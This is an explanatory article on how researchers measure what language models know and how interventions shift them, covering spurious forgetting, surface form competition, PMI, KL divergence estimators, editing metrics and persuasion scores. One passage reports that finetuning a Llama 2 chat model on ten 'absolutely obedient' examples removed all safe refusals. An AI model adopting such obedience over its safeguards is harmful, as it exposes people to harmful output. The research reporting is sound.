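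To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, briefly retrained each copy on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the answers in the test half, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored near zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. These scores count an answer as correct only if all of it matches, while the score that fell to 10% checked only the first token, so if anything the comparison understates the recovery.

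Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps had undone the model's *task alignment*, its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during the new training preserved more of the old performance, with 44% accuracy instead of 11%. The other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

They saw the same pattern with refusals. Training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

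Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that accuracy can even return without practice on the old facts. They trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on facts about invented people and tested it on CounterFact facts it had known before this training. Its accuracy on the CounterFact facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. A researcher who tested only at the low point would have greatly overestimated the loss.

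This happens because the model learns early in training that answers now tend to come from a new group, such as the companies in the new documents. This raises the new group's logits for every question, so all the old facts share the shift. Suppose the right answer to an old question has a logit of 5, a wrong answer from the old group has 2, and an answer from the new group has 1. If training adds 6 to the new group's logit, the right answer's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.12, so accuracy goes from 1 to 0 and surprisal rises from 0.1 to 3.1 bits. The right answer is still 20 times as likely as the wrong answer from the old group.

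Surprisal therefore doesn't protect against this error. Comparing the right answer only with other old answers would help, and so would subtracting the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift in a small model trained on invented biographies, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

But when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, OLMo's recall of the old facts kept falling instead of recovering. Palit and colleagues then removed the strongest direction from each weight update, which restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They studied only one pretrained model, so it isn't clear how common either pattern is. Testing recall at several points in training, after briefly retraining the model on the answer format each time, would show which pattern is present.

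### Wordings that compete

Surprisal has its own problem, because it applies to strings rather than meanings. Suppose a model gives "450°F" a probability of 0.30 and "450 degrees Fahrenheit" a probability of 0.05 before an intervention, and 0.10 and 0.25 afterwards. The surprisal of "450°F" has risen by 1.58 bits, but the total probability of the answer is still 0.35.

Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition*. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, because the model put most of its probability on the right country but very little on that way of writing its name.

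Adding up the wordings solves the problem when a researcher can list them. Katz reduces it by asking for a number on a fixed scale, matching the spacing of normal text and trying several response formats. Where the wordings are too many to list, Holtzman and colleagues correct for how common each one is, using a form of *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI = log₂ [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt) ]

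The neutral prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:", with no question before it. PMI is the number of bits by which the question lowers the answer's surprisal. (Averaged over all pairs of questions and answers, ordinary PMI gives the mutual information between them.)

One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but it has to compete with "bathtub", which isn't on the list. With invented probabilities, the correction works like this:

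| Option | P after the question | P after the neutral prompt | Surprisal after the question (bits) | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 7.97 | 8.64 |
| Puddle | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 6.64 | 4.32 |

The puddle has lower surprisal, but the whirlpool bath has higher PMI because the question makes it 400 times as likely, compared with 20 times for the puddle.

On the largest GPT-3 model, PMI raised accuracy on one set of science questions, OpenBookQA, from 33.2% to 58.0%, and on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. But it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, from 57.6% with raw probability to 53.5%, and on the easy science questions. Its results also depend on the choice of neutral prompt. GPT-3 is an old model, but the competition arises in any model that spreads its probability over strings.

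In a before-and-after comparison, PMI changes by a different amount than surprisal only if the intervention changes the answer's probability after the neutral prompt. Finetuning can easily do this. Suppose that training on documents about cakes raises the probability of "450°F" after a question about baking from 0.02 to 0.32, a gain of 4 bits. If its probability after "the answer is:" also rises from 0.001 to 0.008, then 3 of those bits come from a greater general tendency to write "450°F", and PMI rises by only 1 bit, from 4.32 to 5.32.

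### Documents the model can recite but not use

An obvious way to measure what a model has learned from a document is to take its average surprisal on that document, since training minimises this quantity. Researchers often report it as *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty.

A model can learn to predict a text almost perfectly and still answer most questions about it incorrectly. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until perplexity on the articles reached 1. The model then answered only 27.6% of questions correctly, up from 9.5% before training. Further training on questions about other films raised this to 30.3%. The original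 model answered 72.2% correctly with the article in the prompt, so most of the questions were answerable. Jiang and colleagues called this combination of low perplexity and low accuracy the "perplexity curse".

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already found a more extreme case with invented biographies. Their models learned one biography for each of 100,000 people and could predict the first token of each attribute over 99% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero in most tests, even for a larger model that had been trained on each biography 1,350 times.

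The cause is again teacher forcing, in which the document supplies the tokens before each prediction. In a biography, the model predicts a person's employer after reading their name, birthday, home town, university and subject. It can learn to get the employer from that whole sequence without connecting it to the name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by trying to decode the employer from the model's hidden states at different points in the text. They succeeded about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A question supplies the name without the other details.

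The position of a fact matters for the same reason. *Where is the answer?* (Saito, Sohn and colleagues, 2024) found that models could answer questions about the first sentence of a training document but had trouble with facts from the middle or end. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the birthday always came first and was the only attribute the models could recall fairly often, at 33%.

Varying the text largely fixes the problem. When the training data had five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the simplest dataset rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Synthetic document finetuning uses the same kind of variety on a much larger scale. Jiang and colleagues instead trained their model first on questions alone, then on questions and documents together, which raised accuracy from 30.3% to 48.1%.

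Perplexity is still useful for detecting general damage. Yang, Fu and colleagues measured it on unrelated Wikipedia text and found that it rose only slightly, from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. To find out whether a model has learned a particular fact, though, it is better to measure the surprisal of the answer after a question, with none of the original document in the prompt.

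## Measuring the size of a shift with KL divergence

Unlike the surprisal of a chosen answer, KL divergence can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. For instance, editing what a model knows about the baking temperature of cakes might also change what it writes about bread. KL divergence on questions about bread would show this without a list of right and wrong answers. However, it also counts changes unrelated to knowledge, such as changes in wording.

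### The same answer in different words

Suppose the model in the earlier example with answers A, B and C can give answer A in two wordings, "A" and "It's A". An intervention swaps their probabilities and changes nothing else.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| "It's A" | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B and C contribute nothing, which leaves

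KL(before‖after) = 0.65 log₂(0.65/0.05) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.65) = 2.405 − 0.185 = 2.22 bits

The KL divergence is the same in the other direction because the change is an exact swap. If the researcher first adds up the probabilities of each answer's wordings, A has probability 0.70 both before and after, and the KL divergence is zero. The earlier intervention moved a quarter of the probability from A to B, but its KL divergence was only 0.346 bits, less than a sixth of the value for the change in wording when the wordings are counted separately.

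Adding up wordings can only lower KL divergence, because the total splits into two parts:

KL(over wordings) = KL(over answers) + Σₐ P(a) × KL(over the wordings of a)

Here P is the first distribution in the KL divergence, and the last term compares how the two models divide each answer's probability among its wordings. Neither part can be negative, so the answer part can't exceed the total. This is another case of the data processing inequality, since grouping responses is a form of processing. In the swap, the answer part is zero and the wording part is 0.70 × 3.17 = 2.22 bits. Reporting both parts is better than reporting only the total because it shows how much of the shift is just rephrasing.

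Grouping can also hide a real change. If a script mistakenly put A and B in one group, that group would have probability 0.80 both before and after the earlier intervention, and the KL divergence would be zero even though the answer had changed.

Some responses are hard to assign to a group at all. Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, offer a graded alternative, which they designed for predicting how long people take to read a word. Each pair of responses gets a similarity z between 0 and 1, and the adjusted surprisal of a response r is

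h(r) = −log₂ Σᵣ′ z(r, r′) p(r′)

With a similarity of 0.9 between "A" and "It's A", and zero for other pairs, the swap raises the surprisal of "A" by 0.13 bits instead of 3.70. Choosing the similarity function z is difficult. One option that Meister and colleagues tried uses the angle between two words' vectors, and gives a similarity of 0.5 when the vectors are at right angles. It would probably rate "350" and "450" as very similar, which would hide the effect of editing a temperature.

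### What each direction penalises

Suppose a model divides its probability evenly between two answers, and training then changes the split to 0.99 for one and 0.01 for the other. KL(before‖after) is 2.33 bits, while KL(after‖before) is 0.92 bits. If training instead takes a model from 0.99 and 0.01 to an even split, the two values are swapped.

KL(before‖after) is therefore large when the new model has nearly stopped giving an answer that the old one often gave. KL(after‖before) is large when the new model often gives an answer that the old one almost never gave. A researcher worried about lost knowledge would normally use KL(before‖after), and one looking for unexpected new behaviour would use KL(after‖before).

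Papers often call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but these names depend on which distribution the writer treats as fixed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, treat the original model as fixed and call KL(before‖after) forward. Work on training methods usually treats the training target as fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in that usage, reverse KL is an average over text that the model being trained generates.

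*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses how minimising forward or reverse KL affects a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Minimising forward KL on new data alone removes the old behaviour completely. If a fraction of the data shows the old behaviour, the model keeps it in the same proportion. Minimising reverse KL towards a target that includes the old behaviour preserves some of it. The two cases differ in their targets as well as their directions, so direction alone doesn't explain the different results.

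### Choosing a reference model

The reference is usually the model just before the intervention. For unlearning, it should ideally be the retrained model, because a model that has successfully forgotten should differ from the original.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead compares the model's predictions at 32 random positions in a response with a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the predictions are close enough to uniform on average, the content counts as forgotten. For a vocabulary of V tokens, KL(P‖uniform) equals log V − H(P), so this tests whether entropy is high. The responses that pass are almost always gibberish. That may suit a developer who wants a model to fail at harmful requests, but a model that had never seen the data would still write fluent sentences, so it would not pass.

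### From one token to a whole answer

KL divergence between whole answers breaks down into KL divergences between next tokens. The formula is the *chain rule*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

E stands for an average over texts sampled from P. Say the old and new models both start an answer with "At" 80% of the time and "About" 20% of the time. After "At", the old model continues with "350°F" 90% of the time and "450°F" 10% of the time, and the new model reverses those percentages. After "About", the two models assign the same probabilities. The KL divergence for the first token is zero, so measuring only that token would miss the change. For the second token it is 2.54 bits after "At" and zero after "About", so the total is 0.8 × 2.54 = 2.03 bits.

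Many papers divide the total by the number of tokens. That gives 1.01 bits per token here, but only 0.02 bits if the same change occurs in a 100-token answer.

The choice of positions can reverse a conclusion. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), an unlearning update made a model's worked solutions to maths problems less likely but the short final answers more likely, so the model seemed to have either forgotten something or improved, depending on which was measured.

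The chain rule also requires texts sampled from P. Researchers often run both models over a fixed set of reference answers instead. This is legitimate and takes less compute, but the result measures how much the models differ on those texts, not on texts either model would generate.

### Estimates from samples and partial lists

There are infinitely many possible texts, so nobody can add up the terms for all of them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways to estimate the total. The simplest is to sample texts from P and average log(P/Q). This is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value never is. In the A/B/C example, KL(after‖before) is 0.346 bits, but a single sample gives −0.64 bits if the answer is A, which happens 45% of the time, 1.81 bits if it is B, and zero if it is C.

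Schulman's popular fix adds Q/P − 1 to each sample's ln(P/Q). The result is still right on average and never negative, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. They recommend sampling texts from P and calculating the exact KL divergence over the full vocabulary at every position, instead of using only the sampled token. They prove that this estimate never has higher variance than the simple one, and it needs no extra computation.

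Probabilities for the full vocabulary aren't always available. GPT-3's interface returned only those of the most likely tokens, so *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023) used an approximation. It pooled the top tokens from before and after the intervention, added one entry for everything else, and in each distribution spread the missing probability evenly over the entries without a known value. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the interface returns only the top token, and the probabilities of two answers change from 0.60 and 0.39 to 0.39 and 0.60, with 0.01 left over. The true KL divergence is 0.13 bits, but the approximation replaces both 0.39 and 0.01 with 0.20 in each distribution and gives 0.63 bits.

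Incomplete lists can also make KL divergence infinite, when a token with some probability under P is missing from Q's list. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, avoids this with the *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence*, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two. JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds one bit. For the move from A to B it is 0.073 bits, and it is identical to the mutual information between the coin toss and the answer in the earlier example. JS divergence is still sensitive to wording. Swapping "A" and "It's A" gives 0.44 bits, again about six times as much as the real change of answer.

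### An early attempt to measure knowledge this way

Pezeshkpour proposed using before-and-after comparisons to measure how well a model knows a fact. The researcher gives the model the fact and measures how much its predictions change. If the model already knew the fact, they should barely change. The researcher can put the fact in the prompt ("Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to …") or finetune the model on it. The score is either the change in entropy or KL(before‖after), and a score near zero means that the model knew the fact. (The printed formula for the KL score has a stray minus sign, which would make every score zero or negative.)

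To test the scores, Pezeshkpour needed facts that a model knew to different degrees. He took facts that two older models, BERT and T5, had done badly on, and finetuned the models on sentences that left out more words for some facts than for others. For marriages, the sentences ranged from "John is married to [Niki]" through "Mark married to [Emma]", "Liam to [Ava]" and "William [Sophia]" to just "Noah". He then tested the models on the complete sentences and assumed that they knew a fact better if its training sentence was fuller. For each pair of facts, a score was correct if it ranked the one with the fuller training sentence as better known. He compared the scores with an older method, which used the right answer's rank in the model's list of predictions.

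| Score | BERT: pairs correct (%) | T5: pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer | 51.6 | 30.9 |
| Entropy | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| KL divergence | 74.5 | 67.8 |

Guessing would get 50%, so the rank was barely better than chance for BERT and worse than chance for T5, perhaps because ties counted as errors. Both information-theoretic scores did much better, but KL divergence beat entropy by only 2.3 and 1.4 points.

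This shows that the scores depend on how complete the training sentence was, which may not be the same as how much the model knows. A model trained on "William [Sophia]" might connect the two names well but be less used to the phrase "is married to". The test also included no paraphrases or questions that depend on the fact.

A more basic problem is that a model's predictions can stay the same because it is stubborn. If a model is 99% sure of the wrong spouse and ignores the correction in the prompt, its KL score is almost zero, and the method credits it with knowing a fact that it has wrong. (Persuasion scores, which measure movement towards a chosen answer, at least keep track of direction.)

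Pezeshkpour also tried the KL score on paragraphs that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, wrote about well-known people and things. If the score measures ignorance, it should be higher for facts the model got wrong than for facts it got right. For places of birth, it was 2.50 for wrong facts and 1.34 for correct ones. For capitals, the two scores were almost equal, at 1.68 and 1.74. For shared borders, the score was lower for wrong facts, at 0.16 against 0.25.

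### Where the shift falls

The total KL divergence on an edited prompt can be large whether the edit worked or wrecked the model. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, separate the two by measuring the KL divergence among the other tokens. They remove the target token, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compare the results before and after the edit. The same kind of split as for wordings links this *non-target KL* to the total:

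KL(all tokens) = KL(target against the rest) + P(rest) × KL(non-target)

In the A/B/C example, with B as the target, KL(before‖after) is 0.265 bits. The shift of probability from the rest to B contributes 0.242 bits, and the change in the balance between A and C contributes only 0.024 (the parts don't sum exactly to the total because of rounding).

Jeong and colleagues also use the name KLOD for their editing method. It stops raising the target token's probability once that reaches 0.85, and it penalises changes to the other tokens and to predictions within the prompt. They made 3,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with KLOD and several other methods. In the table below, "edits that worked" is the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly under teacher forcing, and the KL divergences are for the edited prompts.

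| Method | Edits that worked (%) | Unrelated predictions kept (%) | KL, all tokens | KL, non-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.4 | 1.0 | 14.31 | 14.31 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 6.4 | 4.96 | 4.65 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 1.9 | 15.94 | 8.97 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 44.8 | 4.94 | 0.15 |

UltraEdit and KLOD have almost the same total KL divergence, but one installed about a third of the new content and the other nearly all of it. The non-target figures, 4.65 and 0.15, distinguish them. ROME and LocFT-BF also have similar totals but opposite success rates.

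KLOD's training directly minimises the non-target KL on these prompts, so its low score there is expected. It also had the lowest KL divergence on paraphrases, partly because its edits carried over less often (47.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for LocFT-BF). On a Qwen model, however, KLOD's edits carried over more often than LocFT-BF's. On unrelated prompts, KLOD caused the smallest shift of any method but still changed more than half of the model's predictions.

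Averages over positions can hide important changes too. *Sparse but Critical* compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the trained versions' solutions to competition maths problems, the JS divergence from the original model was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The larger shifts were more common near the start of a solution and, to a lesser extent, near the end. Supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate answers written in advance, changed many more positions.

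The few large shifts accounted for the improvement in maths. When the original model wrote the solutions but a small fraction of the tokens came from the trained model, accuracy rose towards the trained model's. Using a similarly small number of the original model's tokens in the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to the original level. If only 20 positions in 1,000 shift, by half a bit each, the average is just 0.01 bits per token, but those 20 could decide whether the answer is right. Where the shifts were large, training mostly changed the balance between tokens that were already likely under the original model. This fits better with steering the model towards solutions it could already reach than with teaching it new content, though the experiments tested reasoning, not factual knowledge.

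Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* that a model's output distribution can also stabilize before its knowledge does. They trained eight Qwen models on German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and had another language model judge whether the trained model's written answers were better than the original's. They also calculated the JS divergence between the token frequencies in the trained model's written answers and those in the original's.

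The judge's preferences reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion training tokens, and the token counts reached 90% of their total shift after 1.9 billion. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Scores for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while scores for factual accuracy kept rising. The models apparently learned to sound like medical texts first, so a comparison of this kind needs a control for style. The timing is uncertain, because only six models had usable curves for both preferences and accuracy, and the difference in timing was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Token counts are also a crude measure, because they ignore word order and would hardly change if a model corrected the name of one drug.

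### Does a small shift mean that the knowledge survived?

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses low KL divergence as evidence that its training method helps maintain a model's underlying knowledge. The method trains a small Llama model to add an "I don't know" marker to its answer when it lacks the relevant fact. The original model first answers each training question five times, and the questions it gets right more often receive more weight in training. Across three sets of questions, KL(before‖after) averaged 3.69 per token with this method and 3.91 with ordinary finetuning.

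The paper's accuracy figures don't support this. On general questions, the new method had a lower KL divergence than ordinary finetuning (3.30 against 3.54) but also lower accuracy (29.8% against 31.0%). On medical questions, it again had a lower KL divergence (2.56 against 3.06) and lower accuracy (18.5% against 20.4%). On science questions, its KL divergence was slightly higher and its accuracy was about the same.

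Accuracy is also an imperfect test of preservation here, because finetuning teaches new answers and the marker seems to lower accuracy. Without the marker, the same weighting averaged 39.2%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary finetuning. A more direct test would be to take the questions the original model got right all five times and count how many the finetuned model still gets right.

The best evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting comes from Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for both supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. They measured forgetting as the drop on six unrelated benchmarks. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised finetuning. KL(before‖after), measured using only data from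 the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting. A curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variance.

To test the idea more thoroughly, they used a tiny network that had learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL(before‖after) explained 96% of the variation and KL(after‖before) 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained about 55% at most. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the 96% in its summary of the finding, but the figure for language models is 71%.)

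They then manipulated KL divergence directly. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally accurate, and they calculated the set that would give the smallest KL divergence from the original network. Supervised finetuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning forgets less because it stays close to the original model. It stays close because it learns from answers the model already gives fairly often. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a larger shift on one task damages another, and they haven't tested the largest models.

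Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) is closer to the problem of implanting facts, because it trains models on documents that contain new knowledge. Its correlations between KL divergence and forgetting were between 0.22 and 0.54 for one set of documents, but three of the four were negative for a biomedical set. Each of these correlations comes from only six training runs, few enough that even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

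The same paper also added a penalty on KL divergence during training, with mixed results. Learning the first set of documents cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths score from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the penalty prevented almost all of the loss. In *CFA* (2026), reinforcement learning on text-only models caused at most 7.2% forgetting on any benchmark, which would have left little for KL divergence to predict.

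"Forgetting" in these studies also includes the loss of skills, not just facts. The document training mainly damaged maths, coding and instruction following, the skills that had improved most in the later stages of the models' original training. As in the experiments on spurious forgetting, some of that loss could be a lost habit of answering in a certain way.

Even a perfect predictor of average forgetting would give little information about any one fact. Suppose training destroys a single fact out of 1,000, so that the probability of the right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.01 and that of one wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.99. KL(before‖after) is 6.50 bits on that question, but if nothing else changes, the average over all 1,000 questions is 0.0065 bits. Sorting the questions by KL divergence and reading both models' answers to the highest-ranked ones is more useful, because the lost fact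 would come first.

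## Measuring how far the prompt decides the answer

A model that has just read "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" may answer "Oz" when asked for Slovenia's capital, or it may still answer "Ljubljana". Its weights are the same either way. KL divergence can measure how far one added text, or *context*, shifts the answer. If a researcher tries many contexts, mutual information can measure how much the answer depends on which one the model has read.

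### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) turned these two measurements into a *persuasion score* for each context and a *susceptibility score* for each *entity* (the person, place or thing that a question is about).

The calculation needs one question, a set of contexts, and a probability p(c) for each context c. Let P(a | c) be the probability of answer a after context c. The average answer distribution is

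M(a) = Σ p(c) P(a | c)

where the sum runs over the contexts. The two scores are

persuasion(c) = KL( P(· | c) ‖ M )

susceptibility = Σ p(c) persuasion(c) = I(context; answer)

The susceptibility score is the mean persuasion score, and it equals the mutual information between the context and the answer. It is zero if the model gives the same answer distribution after every context. It can't exceed the entropy of M, so for a yes-or-no question the maximum is one bit. (Du and colleagues use nats.)

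Du and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open models, in six sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The questions covered 122 relations, such as a country's capital or official language, from a database of facts called YAGO. For each relation, they collected 100 entities, half of them real and half invented by GPT-4, and wrote 600 contexts. A third of the contexts stated an answer plainly, a third added a word like "definitely", and a third denied the answer. The questions were either open ("What is the capital of Slovenia?") or closed ("Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?"). They gave every context the same weight and used only the probabilities for the next token, so "New York" and "New Delhi" would count as the same answer.

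If the persuasion score measures persuasion, contexts that change the model's answer to the one they support should score higher than contexts that leave its original answer in place. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the difference was statistically significant for 59% of relations with open questions but only 34% with closed ones. Du and colleagues suspect that the figure for closed questions is low partly because of the effect of single words. For instance, a "not" anywhere in the context might make the model more likely to answer "No".

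Relevance mattered much more consistently. In every size of model, contexts that mentioned the entity were significantly more persuasive than those that didn't for at least 95% of relations with open questions and 83% with closed questions.

Du and colleagues expected real entities to be less susceptible than invented ones because the real ones had appeared in the model's training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and for 61 with closed ones. The smallest model showed no such difference, perhaps because it had stored too little about the real entities.

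They also counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of the right answer in Pythia's training data. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, so frequency explains only about 5% of the variation in ranks. Common facts seldom had high susceptibility, so a high score is fair evidence that a fact is unfamiliar to the model. A low score is weak evidence that the fact is familiar, because rare facts had both high and low susceptibility.

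### The average answer and the answer without context

The persuasion score compares the model's answers after one context with the average over all the contexts, not with its answers before it reads the context. Later descriptions sometimes miss this, and the two comparisons can give very different results.

In the earlier question, the model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 to answers A, B and C when it has no context. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, a supporting one that argues for A and a contrary one that argues for B.

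| | A | B | C | KL from this row to the average (bits) | KL from this row to no context (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the supporting context | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.362 | 0.176 |
| After the contrary context | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.272 | 1.084 |
| Average of the two | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.313 |

The contrary context changes the model's top answer, and with it the answer distribution's KL divergence from the no-context distribution is six times as large as with the supporting context. The supporting context only raises the probability of the model's original answer, but it has the higher persuasion score, 0.362 against 0.272.

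An identity links the two ways of measuring. Write P₀ for the no-context distribution. For any context and answer, the logarithm splits into two:

log₂ [ P(a | c) / P₀(a) ] = log₂ [ P(a | c) / M(a) ] + log₂ [ M(a) / P₀(a) ]

Now multiply each term by p(c) P(a | c) and add up over all contexts and answers. The left side becomes the average KL divergence from the no-context distribution. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information. In the last term the logarithm doesn't depend on the context, so the weights p(c) P(a | c) add up to M(a), which leaves a KL divergence between M and P₀:

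Σ p(c) KL( P(· | c) ‖ P₀ ) = I(context; answer) + KL( M ‖ P₀ )

In the example, the left side is (0.176 + 1.084) / 2 = 0.630 bits. The mutual information is (0.362 + 0.272) / 2 = 0.317 bits, and the average distribution is 0.313 bits from the no-context one, so

0.630 = 0.317 + 0.313

*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) uses this result under the name "compensation identity". The identity holds for any reference distribution, not just the no-context one. Since KL(M‖P₀) is never negative, the average KL divergence from any reference is at least as large as the mutual information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) uses this to get an upper bound on the mutual information when M is too hard to calculate.

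Of the two parts on the right, mutual information measures how much the answers differ from one context to another, and KL(M‖P₀) measures how far the contexts move the answers as a group. Slocum and colleagues, for example, had 20 system prompts that all argued for the same false fact. Suppose every one of them moved a model from (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) to (0.10, 0.70, 0.20). The susceptibility score over those 20 prompts would be zero because the distribution is the same after each prompt, but the average KL divergence from the no-context distribution would be 1.68 bits. A researcher who wants to know whether a prompt changed the answer should use as the reference either the no-context distribution or the distribution after a neutral text of similar length. The neutral text controls for the effect of having any text there.

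### Why the choice of contexts matters

Mutual information depends on p(c), which the researcher chooses. Raising the probability of the supporting context in the example from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers susceptibility from 0.317 to 0.141 bits, although the model responds to each context as before. At a probability of 1, susceptibility is zero.

One way to remove the dependence on the weights is to report the largest mutual information that any weights can give, known in communication theory as the *channel capacity*. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) reviews and extends a theorem that the capacity equals the smallest possible worst-case KL divergence from a single reference distribution to the distributions after each context. For the two contexts here, the capacity is 0.319 bits, reached when the supporting context has a weight of about 0.54, so equal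 weights were already close to optimal. But the capacity still depends on which contexts are in the set, and adding one very persuasive context could raise it a great deal.

Susceptibility scores in the Pythia experiment also depend on the set of contexts. Only 6 of the 600 contexts for a relation mention any given entity, and the other 594 are about different entities. If all six relevant contexts moved the model from certainty in one answer to certainty in another, and the rest had no effect, the entity's susceptibility would be only 0.08 bits. With the same six relevant contexts and only six irrelevant ones, it would be a full bit. The published scores therefore depend heavily on how much a sentence about one country's capital changes the model's answer about another's. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled contexts may not represent all applications.

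A small sample of contexts also tends to give too low a score. By the compensation identity, the answer distributions in a sample are closer, on average, to their own mean than to the population mean. With a single context, the estimated susceptibility is always zero. Before-and-after comparisons should therefore use the same contexts with the same weights.

### Adding direction and meaning

Neither score depends on which answer gains probability. A context that argues for B gets the same credit whether the model moves to B or, perversely, to C. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) propose a *targeted persuasion score* (TPS) to correct this. The researcher chooses a target distribution T, which usually puts all the probability on one answer, and calculates

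TPS = W(P₀, T) − W(P(· | c), T)

Here W is the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move between answers to turn one distribution into another. The researcher also sets the distance between each pair of answers. TPS is positive if the context brings the model closer to the target and negative if it takes it further away.

When T has all its probability on one answer t, there is only one way to get there, which is to move everything to t. The distance is then an average cost:

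W(P, T) = Σₐ P(a) × cost(a, t)

In the basic version, moving all the probability from any other answer to t counts as a distance of 1, so the distance is 1 − P(t) and TPS is the rise in the target's probability. With B as the target, the contrary context in the example scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and the supporting one scores 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, although both have positive persuasion scores.

Nguyen and colleagues also compare the basic TPS with KL divergence, using a model that starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of four answers. One context moves all the probability to the target, and another moves it all to a wrong answer. Both resulting distributions have a KL divergence of 2 bits from the original, but the basic TPS is 0.75 for the first context and −0.25 for the second.

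Other costs can reflect how close two answers are in meaning. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues set the cost to the difference between the ratings divided by 9. Suppose the target is 9 and the model starts out certain of 3. A review that makes it certain of 7 scores 0.44, and one that makes it certain of 1 scores −0.22. The basic version scores both reviews zero because the probability of a 9 never changes, and KL divergence is infinite for both.

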